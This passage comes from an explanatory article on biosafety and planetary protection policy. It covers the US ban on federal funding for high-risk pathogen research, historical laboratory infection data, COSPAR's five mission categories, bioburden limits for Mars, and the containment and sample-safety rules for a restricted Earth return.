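2. If it could, the scientist and a review committee at the institution do an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency wants to fund the work, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep it from becoming prohibited research.
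4. A single independent review body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.

The review body can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist whose project unexpectedly turns into prohibited research must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

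The ban makes no exception for better containment. A team cannot get federal money for prohibited research by moving it from BSL-3 to BSL-4, and the policy specifies that a risk mitigation plan does not make such research permissible. This goes beyond a tiered scheme, which normally requires stricter safeguards for more hazardous work. But the ban covers only federal funding. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, and it states that stopping all such work in the country would take a new law. The ban also does not cover purely computational research unless an entity of concern is involved, though an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

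*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the federal health preparedness office (ASPR), defends the change as replacing "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single clear standard. Scientists have questioned whether the standard is clear. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. The biosafety expert Gigi Gronvall expects a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

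Lipsitch's concern is understandable, because the policy replaces lists of agents with a judgement about risk, so a scientist has to predict both the result of an experiment and its effect on society. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which the policy does not quantify. The tuberculosis projects show the difficulty, because drug resistance is on the list of outcomes, but tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

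Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology raises a different objection in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He argues that stopping research on detecting and treating disease has its own risks, so he favors investing in facilities and training that let researchers work safely. This argument relies on containment, so its strength depends on how often containment fails.

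The new policy was in force by late 2026, but many of the procedures for carrying it out were not yet in place. Agencies had until 17 November to publish detailed guidance. In mid-November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed the flagged projects as paused until NIH set its own requirements. NIH's older genetic engineering guidelines remained in force while the agency considered comments on its draft replacement.

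### Whether the levels prevent infections

The best-known early evidence on laboratory infections comes from surveys that the American researchers Sulkin and Pike began in the 1940s. Richardson and Barkley used the surveys to justify the 1984 manual.

In 1951, Sulkin and Pike reported 1,342 infections, based on a questionnaire they had sent to 5,000 laboratories. Only a third of these infections had appeared in the scientific literature, and about 3% of those infected had died. Later updates brought the total to 3,921 by 1976. Brucellosis, typhoid and tuberculosis were among the most common diseases.

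Researchers could link fewer than 20% of the 3,921 infections to a known accident. In most of the others, the person had worked with the microbe, and airborne droplets were a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. Most of the documented accidents in the 1951 survey involved needles or sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth.

These findings support banning mouth pipetting, a known cause of infection, and using safety cabinets, since workers may be breathing in microbes without noticing. The surveys cannot show that the four levels work, because the data predate them. Nobody knew how many people had worked with each microbe, or for how long, so researchers could rarely calculate an infection rate.

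A few studies did compare laboratory staff with other people. A Danish survey in 1974 found hepatitis seven times as often in clinical chemistry staff as in the general population, and a 1976 survey in England found five times the risk of tuberculosis in medical laboratory workers. Both show that the work was dangerous, but neither compares containment levels.

Newer counts are smaller. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024, searched journals and media reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 infections and eight deaths. Half of the infections involved one type of salmonella, a BSL-2 agent. A search of published reports misses unpublished cases, which made up two thirds of the 1951 total, so the lower count doesn't prove that safety has greatly improved since 1976. Far more people work at BSL-2 than at BSL-4, and nobody has a reliable count of them, so the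 salmonella infections don't show that BSL-2 is less safe.

The record on spread to the public is more reassuring, though not entirely. The CDC recorded 109 infections among its own laboratory staff between 1947 and 1973, none of which spread to family or other contacts. But smallpox escaped from English laboratories in 1973 and 1978, and the people first infected passed it to three others. In 2004, researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, which spread outside the laboratory and killed the mother of one of them. Averages over many ordinary infections are therefore a poor guide to the rare escape of a pathogen that spreads easily, which was the main worry about the H5N1 experiments.

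Better reporting would help, because NIH's current guidelines apply only to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. They require immediate reports of obvious exposures at BSL-2, and of even potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4, but they don't cover a technician who catches tuberculosis from an unmodified culture. According to NIH's summary (2026), the draft replacement would extend to unmodified microbes that cause human disease and would require institutions to report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection.

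## The five mission categories and what each requires (1984–2026)

In July 1984, four months after the American biosafety manual came out, COSPAR replaced its single limit on the probability of contamination with five mission categories. COSPAR numbered them like biosafety levels, but only Categories I to IV form a sequence. The five categories cover two separate concerns, damage to science at the target and danger to the Earth.

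### From one limit to five categories

The categories came out of a study at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In *A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection*, Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues (1981) objected to the guesswork about microbial growth in the old rules, but they also found other faults. The rules demanded too much of some missions, such as the Voyager flights past the outer planets, and were ambiguous for others, such as Pioneer Venus. They ignored organic materials in the spacecraft, which could confuse a later search for the chemistry of life even if every microbe on board was dead. They also treated all sample returns alike, whether from the Moon or Mars. In practice, each new project had to negotiate its own requirements, and many asked for waivers.

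Barengoltz and colleagues wanted detailed requirements to be the exception. Most missions would only have to file documents, and numerical limits would apply only to missions that went to Mars or brought samples back. A project could find its category by answering a few questions:

1. Will the spacecraft touch another body and then return to Earth? If so, it is Category V.
2. If not, is any of its targets of biological interest? If none is, it is Category I.
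3. Might any target have life, or the precursors or remains of life, or is there some other serious concern about contaminating it? If not, the mission is Category II.
4. Will the spacecraft touch that target? It is Category III if it won't and Category IV if it will.

A Category V mission could avoid the strictest rules if scientists had declared everything it touched "safe for Earth return". Such missions became the unrestricted subclass.

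Donald DeVincenzi of NASA, Pericles Stabekis and Jack Barengoltz developed the proposal that NASA took to COSPAR in 1982, and published it in 1983. A COSPAR workshop endorsed new guidelines on 2 July 1984, and COSPAR adopted them that month. In the decision, reproduced in *COSPAR Policy Development Process* (Stabekis, 2017), COSPAR deleted the sentence that made a 1 in 1,000 chance of contamination the guiding criterion. It replaced it with controls for "certain space mission/target planet combinations", using the five categories from the 1983 paper.

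COSPAR adopted the paper's definitions but not its list of which missions belonged in which category, leaving those assignments to "best multidisciplinary scientific advice". Scientists could therefore reassign a body without changing the definitions, as they later did with the Moon and Pluto. The 1981 study put both among the bodies of no biological interest, but missions to the Moon are now Category II, and missions to Pluto, as an Icy World, start in Category III or IV.

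NASA applied the categories to all its solar system missions from 1989, beginning with the Galileo mission to Jupiter. COSPAR still gives the old limit of 1 in 1,000 as the default for calculations where no other number applies, and a Category IV mission still needs an analysis of its probability of contamination. The main practical effect of the 1984 decision was that most other missions no longer needed that analysis.

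### How Viking became the yardstick for Mars landers

The 1984 scheme had a single category for all Mars landers, whether they were looking for life or measuring the weather. In 1990 NASA asked the National Research Council for new advice. The Council's 1992 report concluded that Earth organisms had a negligible chance of growing on Mars, so preventing their spread was no longer the main reason to reduce the number of microbes on a lander. The remaining reason was that those microbes could spoil a search for life on the same mission or a later one.

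The Council therefore recommended that every lander be at least as clean as Viking was before heat sterilisation. Only landers with instruments for detecting living organisms would also need to be sterilised as Viking was.

COSPAR adopted this advice in 1994 by dividing Category IV for Mars. Category IVa covered landers without life-detection instruments and limited their bioburden to Viking's level before sterilisation. Category IVb covered landers with those instruments and required Viking's level after sterilisation, or a lower one if the instruments were sensitive enough to need it. Teams sending orbiters to Mars could either show that the spacecraft would stay in orbit for long enough or make it as clean as an unsterilised Viking lander.

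By 2002, the rules were scattered across several decades of resolutions and decisions. COSPAR and the International Astronomical Union held a workshop in Williamsburg, Virginia, that April to prepare a single policy, which COSPAR approved in Houston in October. The new policy added Category IVc for missions to special regions, the places on Mars where Earth organisms might be able to replicate. Because of that risk, the category's stricter limits apply even to landers without life-detection instruments.

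Later editions kept this structure. COSPAR (2024) gathered the category rules into one chapter and added a summary table without changing their technical content.

### What each category requires in 2026

The table summarises the 2026 policy. COSPAR calls its own lists examples of what a mission may need, so the details vary between missions.

| Category | Documents | Flight path | Cleanroom | Organic inventory | Control of microbes |
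| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or nothing | Keep hardware from hitting protected bodies | No | No | No |
| II | A short plan and brief reports | As for Category I | Only for the outer planets and their moons | Mainly for lunar landers | No |
| III | More detailed plans, including contamination control | Also limit the chance of an accidental impact | Yes | If an impact is likely enough | Sometimes |
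| IV | Also plans for counting and killing microbes | As for Category III | Yes | Yes | Yes, with measurements |
| V, unrestricted | Those of the outbound category | Those of the outbound category | Those of the outbound category | Those of the outbound category | Those of the outbound category |
| V, restricted | Those of the outbound category, plus plans for the return | Also prevent a destructive impact on the Earth or the Moon | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus containment of the returned material |

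**Category I.** The policy is slightly inconsistent about this category. One of its tables lists no documents, while another lists documentation and "trajectory biasing", which means choosing a flight path that keeps discarded hardware away from a protected body. The tables are easier to reconcile in practice, because even a mission with an uninteresting target might hit Mars by accident.

According to *Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026), ESA applies its planetary protection rules to every mission that leaves Earth orbit. Teams behind space telescopes such as Gaia and Euclid have to show that the spacecraft and its launcher are unlikely enough to hit Mars, or to contaminate Jupiter's moon Europa or Saturn's moon Enceladus. They can do this simply by showing that the spacecraft's propulsion is too weak.

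For a **Category II** mission, the team writes a short plan before launch and brief reports before launch, after launch, after reaching the target and at the end of the mission. These reports are mainly useful for recording where the hardware ended up, and do little to prevent contamination. A scientist who later finds an unexpected organic compound can use them to check whether a spacecraft crashed nearby.

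The organic inventory lists every organic material whose total mass on the spacecraft exceeds 1 kg, so that researchers can recognise these materials if they find them later. COSPAR does not forbid any of them.

**Category III** requirements mostly concern accidental impacts, since flybys and orbiters aren't supposed to touch their target. The rocket's upper stage is a particular problem because it leaves Earth on nearly the same path as the spacecraft but isn't cleaned to the same standard. Engineers can aim both slightly away from Mars and have the spacecraft correct its course after they separate. COSPAR allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any part of the launch vehicle hits Mars within 50 years of launch.

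Builders assemble the spacecraft in a cleanroom that meets at least the ISO 8 standard, which limits the number of particles in the air. They may also have to reduce the spacecraft's bioburden.

In a **Category IV** mission, the team expects the spacecraft to touch the planet, so it has to know how many microbes are on the hardware. Technicians swab or wipe the surfaces and grow any microbes they collect. The team may have to sterilise the parts that will touch the planet and enclose them in a bioshield, a barrier that keeps microbes off until launch.

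**Category V** adds nothing to the outbound requirements if the return is unrestricted. If the return is restricted, the team must also contain or sterilise everything that has touched the target, and contain the samples.

A body other than the mission's main target can determine its requirements. ESA's Rosetta was headed for a comet, normally a Category II target, but Category III considerations applied because it had to fly past Mars. Sinibaldi also puts BepiColombo in Category II, although its destination, Mercury, is a Category I body. This is probably because it flew past Venus on the way.

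COSPAR recommends that missions report their methods and calculations within six months of launch, and report within a year of the mission's end which areas they may have contaminated.

### The figures for Mars

Most of the policy's precise numbers apply to Mars. The table gives spores as NASA's standard heat test counts them.

| Mission | Limit | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| III (flyby or orbiter) | At most a 1% chance of hitting Mars in the first 20 years after launch and 5% in the next 30 years, or the Category IVa bioburden limits | To keep a spacecraft that nobody has thoroughly cleaned off the surface while scientists are searching for life |
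| IVa (lander not looking for living organisms) | 300,000 spores on surfaces, an average of 300 per square metre, and 500,000 in total | To limit contamination that could mislead later missions |
| IVb (lander looking for living organisms) | The IVa limits, plus 30 surface spores on the whole lander or on the equipment that handles samples | To stop the mission from detecting life it brought from Earth |
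| IVc (lander entering a special region) | The IVa limits, plus 30 surface spores on the whole lander or, if it moves into the region after landing, on the parts that touch it | To keep Earth microbes out of places where they might multiply |

The orbiter limits cover 50 years because that is COSPAR's period of biological exploration for Mars. The period restarts with each launch, unlike the fixed period COSPAR set in 1969.

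An orbiter's team may accept a 5% chance of impact in the later decades, 500 times the chance allowed for the launch vehicle. The looser limit makes sense because an orbiter has to fly close to Mars to do its job, whereas engineers can steer an empty rocket stage away fairly easily. The limit still constrains the choice of orbit, since the thin upper atmosphere slows a low orbiter and eventually brings it down. Sinibaldi expects future orbiters flying below about 300 km to need more work for this reason.

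For landers, the average of 300 spores per square metre is often the stricter limit. A spacecraft would need 1,000 square metres of surface, inside and out, to carry 300,000 spores at that density, and one with 400 square metres could carry only 120,000. The total of 500,000 also includes microbes trapped in joints and inside materials such as paint and glue. These microbes don't easily reach the Martian environment unless the spacecraft breaks up.

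COSPAR says the IVa limits came from a long effort to allow for a 1 in 10,000 probability of suitable growth conditions on Mars. The National Research Council traces them to the cleanliness that Viking's builders achieved. Both accounts can be true, but neither is based on evidence that 300,000 spores are harmless and 400,000 are not. The limits are best read as a cleanliness standard that engineers know how to meet.

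The figure of 30 is even less direct, because engineers calculate it from a count of the spores made before sterilisation. They then apply a process that kills a known fraction of those spores. Dry heat at 125 °C kills 90% of the spores on a surface in a known time, and four such periods give Viking's 10,000-fold reduction. NASA credits the reduction without requiring another count, so any error in the first count carries over to the final figure.

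A team can avoid baking the whole lander by isolating the equipment that handles samples. ESA's Rosalind Franklin rover, a Category IVb mission, takes this approach. *Habitability on Early Mars and the Search for Biosignatures* explains that the drill and everything else that touches a sample must stay sterile and free of organic contamination, while the rest of the rover and the lander meet the IVa limits. Inside the rover's "ultraclean zone", the limit is 0.03 spores per square metre, a ten-thousandth of the general density limit. The rover may not enter a special region because the parts outside the zone are not clean enough.

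Whether a mission is in Category IVa or IVb depends on its instruments as well as its destination. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021) lists NASA's Curiosity rover in IVa, and the Phoenix lander and the Mars 2020 mission in IVb. All three landed on Mars, and a microbe that fell off any of them would behave the same regardless of the instruments on board, so the extra cleaning in IVb mainly protects the mission's own results.

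### What the requirements cost

Arguments about stricter or looser categories are often about cost, but for a long time there was little data on it. Since about 2006, ESA had discussed whether it could afford Category IV missions at all. Silvio Sinibaldi, the agency's planetary protection officer, presented a study of the question to COSPAR's Panel in Athens in January 2026.

He interviewed teams and reviewed records from ESA missions as far back as Giotto, a comet probe launched in 1985. He counted four kinds of cost: facilities and software, planetary protection staff, changes to spacecraft design or operation, and consumables such as swabs and cleanroom clothing.

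| Category | Estimated share of mission cost | Main expense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I and II | Nothing extra | Ordinary engineering staff do the work |
| III | Less than 1% | Calculating the chance of impact or contamination |
| IV, Mars landers | Up to about 5% | Cleanrooms, laboratories and new methods |
| V, restricted | No separate figure | Safety is part of the whole design |

The Category III estimate includes JUICE, a mission to Jupiter's icy moons that had to meet demanding requirements. Its team needed less than one person-year of extra work to develop and check the necessary software. The spacecraft also has shielded vaults for its electronics, but the team would have needed most of these measures anyway to protect it from Jupiter's radiation.

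For Mars landers, more than half of the planetary protection cost was for facilities and developing methods. The largest share was for Beagle 2, the British-led lander of 2003, whose facilities may have taken 10–15% of the mission's cost because Europe had never built a cleanroom of that kind for a Mars lander. The next project, ExoMars, could not reuse the cleanroom because it was too small for the rover. Staff costs were more modest. About nine engineers and five laboratory technicians worked on planetary protection for the rover, Rosalind Franklin, and carried out about 12,200 microbe tests on it and the module that carries it to Mars.

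These estimates are useful but hard to check from outside ESA. Contracts with industry prevented Sinibaldi from publishing absolute costs, and records for the older missions were incomplete. The percentages also depend on how he divided shared expenses. For example, a rover that looks for traces of life needs a very clean drill for scientific reasons, so someone has to decide how much of the cleaning to count as planetary protection. Sinibaldi is also responsible for applying the requirements whose cost he is assessing. The Open University's *OU researchers lead international advances in planetary protection* describes the study as part of his doctoral research there, and it has since appeared in a journal, which gives some reassurance.

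*Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* argues that cleaning a spacecraft well enough for a special region, as the strictest category requires, is very expensive. It cites an earlier study of Mars sample return, which reported that most spacecraft designers expected extraordinary costs if modern electronics had to withstand Viking's heat treatment. John Rummel and Catharine Conley, both former planetary protection officers at NASA, had disputed that such cleaning is so expensive.

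ESA's study cannot settle this dispute because none of its landers was in Category IVc. Rosalind Franklin comes closest, but only its sample-handling equipment has to be that clean. The estimate of 5% is good evidence against the claim that planetary protection makes Mars landers in general unaffordable, but it is little help in estimating the cost of sterilising an entire modern lander.

*Testing The Hypothesis, 'Planetary Protection Is Expensive' From The ESA Perspective* gives no percentage for a restricted return because safety has to be an essential part of such a mission, according to the abstract in Cowing (2026). Treating containment as essential is reasonable, but a government deciding whether to pay for a sample return would still want to know how much cheaper the mission would be without it.

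### Telling restricted from unrestricted return

COSPAR has already assigned a subclass to returns from some bodies. Returns from the Moon, Venus and Mercury are unrestricted, and so are returns from asteroids that were strongly heated but did not melt into separate layers. Returns from Mars are restricted. Missions returning from carbonaceous asteroids (dark bodies rich in carbon compounds), comets and Icy Worlds must go through a test to determine their subclass.

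The test comes from the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Biological Potential in Samples Returned from Planetary Satellites* (1998). The report covers only two ways of handling samples: strict containment, or no special containment beyond what scientists need for their research. It has no equivalent of BSL-2 or BSL-3 for intermediate cases.

Each of the group's six questions concerns a condition that would make containment unnecessary. Two Japanese missions, for example, were unrestricted returns. The first Hayabusa spacecraft, which the National Research Council discussed in 1998 under its earlier name, MUSES-C, brought back dust from the dry, stony asteroid Itokawa in 2010. Hayabusa2 brought back material from the carbonaceous asteroid Ryugu in 2020.

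The answers in the table are illustrative, not a record of the official assessments. They use what scientists learned from the samples, whereas the official decisions came before launch and had to rely on telescope observations and meteorite studies.

| Does most of the scientific evidence indicate that... | Itokawa | Ryugu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. there was never liquid water in or on the body? | Uncertain | No |
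| 2. there were never energy sources that living things could use? | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 3. there was never enough organic matter to support life, or enough carbon dioxide or carbonates with the chemicals needed to make it? | Uncertain | No |
| 4. the body was heated above 160 °C after its liquid water disappeared? | Yes | No |
| 5. there is or was enough radiation to sterilise Earth life? | Plausibly yes | Uncertain |
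| 6. equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, for example in meteorites? | Yes | Yes |

A return is restricted only if the answer to every question is "no" or "uncertain". Dust from Itokawa easily qualifies for unrestricted return for at least two reasons. It matches a common type of meteorite, and that type was once heated to several hundred degrees.

Ryugu is a harder case. Its samples contain minerals that formed in liquid water and organic compounds that include amino acids, and they show no sign of strong heating afterwards. Radiation could justify an unrestricted return, since cosmic rays damage anything near an asteroid's surface over millions of years. But Hayabusa2 made a crater to collect some material from below the surface, where the rock gives more protection. The strongest argument for an unrestricted return is that similar material already reaches Earth naturally,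 since Ryugu's samples closely resemble a rare group of carbonaceous meteorites.

NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which returned a sample of the carbonaceous asteroid Bennu in 2023, was also an unrestricted return. A sample from a carbonaceous asteroid can therefore be exempt from containment even if the asteroid contains water and is rich in organic matter, both of which scientists look for when they search for life.

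The argument from natural delivery is that similar rocks already fall to Earth, so a spacecraft would add little to a risk the Earth has always faced. Unlike evidence of heating, this doesn't suggest that the body is lifeless, yet COSPAR's general definition of an unrestricted return requires a scientific consensus that the body has no indigenous life.

It also depends on what "equivalent" means. A meteorite may have spent millions of years in space as a small rock, with little protection from radiation, and then survived a violent entry into the atmosphere. A spacecraft can deliver a shielded sample in a few years. This difference probably doesn't matter much for an asteroid with no sign of life, but it matters more for Mars, since Martian meteorites also reach the Earth. COSPAR does not apply the six questions to Mars, so the arrival of Martian meteorites does not make a Martian sample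 unrestricted.

### How the test treats doubt

The test is cautious in that it requires containment when scientists know too little to answer any of the questions, so nobody has to show that a body has life before its samples are contained. But one "yes" is enough to avoid containment, however worrying the other five answers are. This is logical if the "yes" is certain. For example, if heat sterilised a body, it makes no difference whether that body once had water.

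The difficulty is that the answers are not certain. The policy asks for the "preponderance of scientific evidence", which could mean only that something is more likely than not. Consider two imaginary bodies:

- On the first, there is a 51% chance that strong heating killed everything, and the other five conditions are known to be false. The answer about heating is "yes", so the return is unrestricted, even though there is a 49% chance that none of the six conditions holds.
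- On the second, each of the six conditions has a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others. Every answer is "no" or "uncertain", so the return is restricted. But the chance that none of the conditions holds is only 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

The test would therefore require containment for the sample that is more likely to be safe. Real cases are less extreme, because the conditions are not independent and expert reviewers would probably want much better evidence than 51% before answering "yes". A sample that fails all six conditions is also not necessarily dangerous. The National Research Council pointed out that harm would also require a living thing to exist on the body, end up in the sample and be able to cause harm on Earth. But the example shows why the strength of the evidence for a single "yes" matters more than the number of questions that point the same way.

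Wrongly classifying a sample return as unrestricted is hard to correct. The team for an unrestricted return doesn't have to build containment into the spacecraft, and it can't add any after launch. If new evidence moves the mission into the restricted subclass during the flight and the team cannot assure a safe return, COSPAR's policy is to abandon the sample and keep the spacecraft away from the Earth and the Moon.

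### Why the numbers are not a single scale

The five categories do not form a single scale of danger, because Category V does not follow the order of the first four. Leslie Tennen's overview for the International Institute of Space Law describes all five as having "increasing levels of planetary protection" according to their importance in the search for life, which is a fair description only of Categories I to IV.

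Categories I to IV rank missions by how much damage contamination could do at the target, not by danger to people. A Category IV lander brings nothing back, so the worst it can do is mislead scientists or harm any life on Mars. Even a body very hostile to life could move up the scale if researchers came to think its chemistry held clues to the origin of life.

Category V applies to missions returning to the Earth or the Moon. Its two subclasses, unrestricted and restricted Earth return, have very different requirements. Hayabusa2's return from Ryugu was unrestricted and needed no containment. The mission's outbound leg was Category II, so it had lighter requirements than a Category III Mars orbiter.

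The category number alone is therefore less informative than a biosafety level. BSL-4 means that a laboratory has the strictest containment, while Category V means only that a mission is bringing something back. The closest counterpart to BSL-4 in COSPAR's scheme is the restricted subclass of Category V, not Category IV.

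## What a restricted Earth return requires (1997–2026)

On a restricted Earth return, the mission team must treat everything it brings back as possibly alive and possibly harmful until someone sterilises it or shows that it is safe. This applies to all samples from Mars and some from small bodies and Icy Worlds. No spacecraft has made a restricted return since COSPAR created the subclass. Engineers have tested some of the equipment, but nobody has run the whole process.

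Many of the rules go back to the National Academies' *Mars Sample Return* (1997), which recommended that NASA contain Martian samples and treat them as hazardous until proven otherwise. It also warned that NASA would need new technology to contain a sample, check the seal in flight, and sterilise the sample without destroying its geochemical evidence.

Under the 2026 policy, COSPAR expects the team to:

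1. clean the outbound spacecraft, so that Earth microbes don't end up in the sample
2. "break the chain of contact" with the target body, so that no loose material from it travels home on the spacecraft
3. prevent a destructive impact on the Earth or the Moon
4. contain all unsterilised samples, and all unsterilised hardware that touched the target
5. test the samples for life and biological hazards, or sterilise them by a proven process, before distributing any part of them.

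Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025) call the underlying principle "assured containment" in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* and describe it as central to NASA's and ESA's planning. They would keep it until scientists better understand how likely Martian samples are to contain unidentified microbes.

### A clean flight out

A spacecraft that collects samples on the Martian surface must meet the Category IVb limits for the outbound leg of its mission, unless COSPAR specifically exempts it. This applies even if the spacecraft carries no instruments for detecting life, because laboratories on Earth will test the samples for signs of life.

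Martian rock is easy to contaminate because it contains little organic material. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater in 2021, has been collecting samples of about 10–25 g each. McDonnell, Teece and colleagues (2026), in *Mars sample return campaign*, expect organic carbon concentrations below about 10–40 parts per million. A 10 g sample at 10 parts per million would contain 0.1 mg of organic carbon, so even a trace of lubricant from the rover could matter.

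Cleaning never removes all contamination, so the team also records what remains. Technicians keep "witness plates", clean surfaces that collect the same contamination as the hardware, and make a genetic inventory of microbes from the cleanroom and the sampling equipment. If one of those microbes turns up in a returned tube, scientists will suspect that the spacecraft carried it from Earth.

### Breaking the chain of contact

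COSPAR defines breaking the chain of contact as keeping any material from another habitable world out of the Earth–Moon system unless it has been sterilised or contained. A "sample" includes material that sticks to the spacecraft by accident. The rock inside a sealed tube is therefore easier to deal with than the dust on the outside of the tube, on the container that holds it, and on anything that touches the container.

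NASA and ESA planned to deal with this with separate spacecraft. A small rocket would carry the container from the Martian surface into orbit, where an orbiter that had never landed would catch it. The orbiter would seal the dusty container inside clean vessels, put those into an entry capsule, and leave exposed equipment behind before returning to Earth.

Dust can get into the seam of any seal. A trapped grain may hold the seal slightly open or end up on the outside of the finished vessel. Heating the seam would sterilise it, but engineers would then have to keep the heat away from the rock samples.

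Sunlight and vacuum may help sterilize the outside of a spacecraft. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces*, a 2026 study, concludes that conditions in low Mars orbit can inactivate microbes on outer surfaces and dust particles within a few Martian days. This result is more reassuring for a thin film of dust in full sunlight than for grains in a shaded joint, and experiments with Earth microbes can only suggest how a Martian one would respond.

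### The Genesis crash

COSPAR's ban on a destructive impact is absolute, and NASA's Genesis mission showed in 2004 how one can happen. The spacecraft had collected solar wind particles, and helicopters were waiting over Utah to catch its capsule as it descended by parachute. On 8 September the parachutes did not open. The capsule hit the desert at about 193 mph (310 km/h) and was badly damaged and contaminated, according to ECOticias' *According to a new scientific proposal, NASA may need a kind of* (2026).

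Investigators traced the failure to small switches meant to sense the capsule slowing down. The design had them backwards. The crash broke many of the collector plates and let in desert dirt, but scientists recovered useful data from the fragments.

Genesis carried solar wind samples, which are not considered a biological hazard, so its return was unrestricted and the crash was a scientific loss rather than a safety problem. The same crash with Martian soil on board would have scattered the soil over the desert, and no cleanup crew could have shown that it had found every grain.

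NASA and ESA planned a Mars capsule without a parachute, because a parachute could fail. The capsule's structure would absorb the impact with the ground and keep the inner vessels sealed. Engineers have to show that the seals would survive a hard landing, including one on a rock or at a bad angle, which they can test by dropping capsules on Earth. They don't have to show that a sequence of switches, explosive charges and parachutes would still work after years in space.

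### When the sample has to stay in space

Under COSPAR's abandonment rule, a spacecraft that has already collected its sample should not return to the Earth or the Moon in two cases. The first is an unrestricted return that becomes restricted in flight and cannot come home safely. The second is a restricted return whose team thinks the containment may have failed and cannot sterilise the sample.

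The rule applies when a containment system is "thought to be compromised", so the team doesn't need proof of a leak. This is sensible because nobody can inspect a seal in deep space, but it means the rule depends heavily on what the sensors can detect. A mission could lose its sample because of a faulty sensor, and a team with no sensor on a particular seal would have no reason to suspect a leak there. In 1997, the National Academies wanted NASA to develop in-flight verification, among other technologies.

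The rule also affects the flight path. So that the team can still abandon the sample, the spacecraft has to approach on a path that misses the Earth and aim for the landing site only after the team has checked the seals. NASA and ESA planned for their orbiter to release the capsule a few days before arrival and then steer away. Nobody could have diverted the capsule after that, so the last useful check would have come before release.

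The greatest doubt is whether an agency would obey the rule. It would have to throw away the result of a decade's work and billions of dollars because of an ambiguous reading, and COSPAR could not force it to. NASA weakened the Apollo quarantine, which is not an encouraging precedent, but its strongest reason was the safety of the crew, which would not apply to a robotic mission.

Abandoning the spacecraft is hardly an option when astronauts are on board. COSPAR's guidelines for crewed Mars missions call for a quarantine capability during and after the flight, and rank protecting the Earth as the highest planetary protection priority. They include no rule for leaving a crew in space if quarantine fails.

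### Deciding when a sample is safe

Once the sample is in a laboratory, someone has to decide whether any of it can leave. One way to decide is to test it for hazards, as NASA did when it exposed mice, quail and oysters to moon dust. COSPAR's policy still requires biohazard testing or proven sterilisation. But according to a note to the same section, a universal test, or even a proven sterilisation process, is unlikely to be credible until someone has looked for evidence of life in the samples.

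Scientists need some idea of a hazard to design a test for it. A microbe might harm only one species of plankton, or take ten years to cause harm, and a laboratory cannot test every species for every length of time. Sterilisation has a similar problem, since a process can only be proven to kill Earth organisms. If scientists find a Martian organism, they can study it and design tests around it.

Kminek, Benardini and colleagues (2022), in *COSPAR Sample Safety Assessment Framework*, first tried to evaluate whether Martian samples could harm the Earth. They concluded that predicting the effects of introducing life into a new environment is practically impossible even for Earth organisms, so they narrowed the question to whether scientists can rule out Martian life in the samples.

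The framework starts by assuming that the samples contain Martian life, whereas a scientist claiming a discovery would normally start by assuming that they don't. Its four parts are a plan for choosing subsamples, a sequence of tests, Bayesian statistics for combining the results, and criteria for the decision. If the results exclude Martian life with enough confidence, the samples can leave containment. Otherwise, including when the results are unclear, the samples stay in containment for a "hold and critical review", in which experts examine the safety measures and decide what to do next.

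### The three-step protocol

The framework did not include laboratory instructions, so NASA and ESA assembled a team to write them. The team worked from September 2023 to August 2024. McDonnell and colleagues describe the result, which the two agencies were still considering when their article appeared in May 2026.

The team defined a biological hazard as a biologically active Martian agent "capable of causing substantial harm to any component of the Earth's biosphere". Besides agents that cause disease, this would include an organism that crowded out an Earth species by competing for the same resources.

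The protocol has three steps:

1. Measure how much the material varies within and between tubes, and use that to calculate how many subsamples to test.
2. Compare the organic molecules in each subsample with the "abiotic baseline", the mixture that chemistry would produce without life.
3. If something doesn't fit the baseline, work out whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from Earth.

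The second step does not assume that Martian life uses DNA. Chemistry without life tends to produce a wide spread of molecules, while living things build large structures from a fairly small set of parts. Teece, Beaty and colleagues (2025), in *The abiotic background as a central component*, describe this approach as rigorous but feasible, and say it uses up little of the sample. They also say that the abiotic baseline needs more research. This is a significant gap, because scientists need to know the baseline well to recognise departures from it.

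Age matters in the third step because a fossil can't reproduce. Long molecules such as proteins break down fairly quickly on geological timescales under Martian radiation and oxidation, so finding only small, altered fragments would suggest something long dead. The team would treat such a sample as non-hazardous if the statistics supported it. A sample would stay in containment if it held molecules that looked recent and didn't match known contamination.

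McDonnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical test or series of tests can rule out extraterrestrial microbes. They also found no definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry is alive and able to reproduce.

Sensitivity is another limit. The article cites a sequencing device that can identify species from 2 picograms of DNA without copying it first. That is the DNA of around 400 typical bacteria, at about 5 femtograms each. Copying the DNA would make smaller amounts detectable, but the team decided against it for the initial assessment because copying also multiplies Earth contamination and works only on molecules very similar to our own.

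### What a clean result is worth

The statistics behind the protocol are unpublished, but a simplified version shows what they have to do. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a tube contains Martian life. Let *d* be the chance that testing one subsample would detect that life if it were in the tube. After *n* subsamples have all come back clean, the remaining probability is:

P(life) = p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

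The table gives the number of clean subsamples needed to bring this below 1 in a million. The target and the inputs are illustrative.

| Probability of life before testing | Chance that one subsample reveals it | Clean subsamples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
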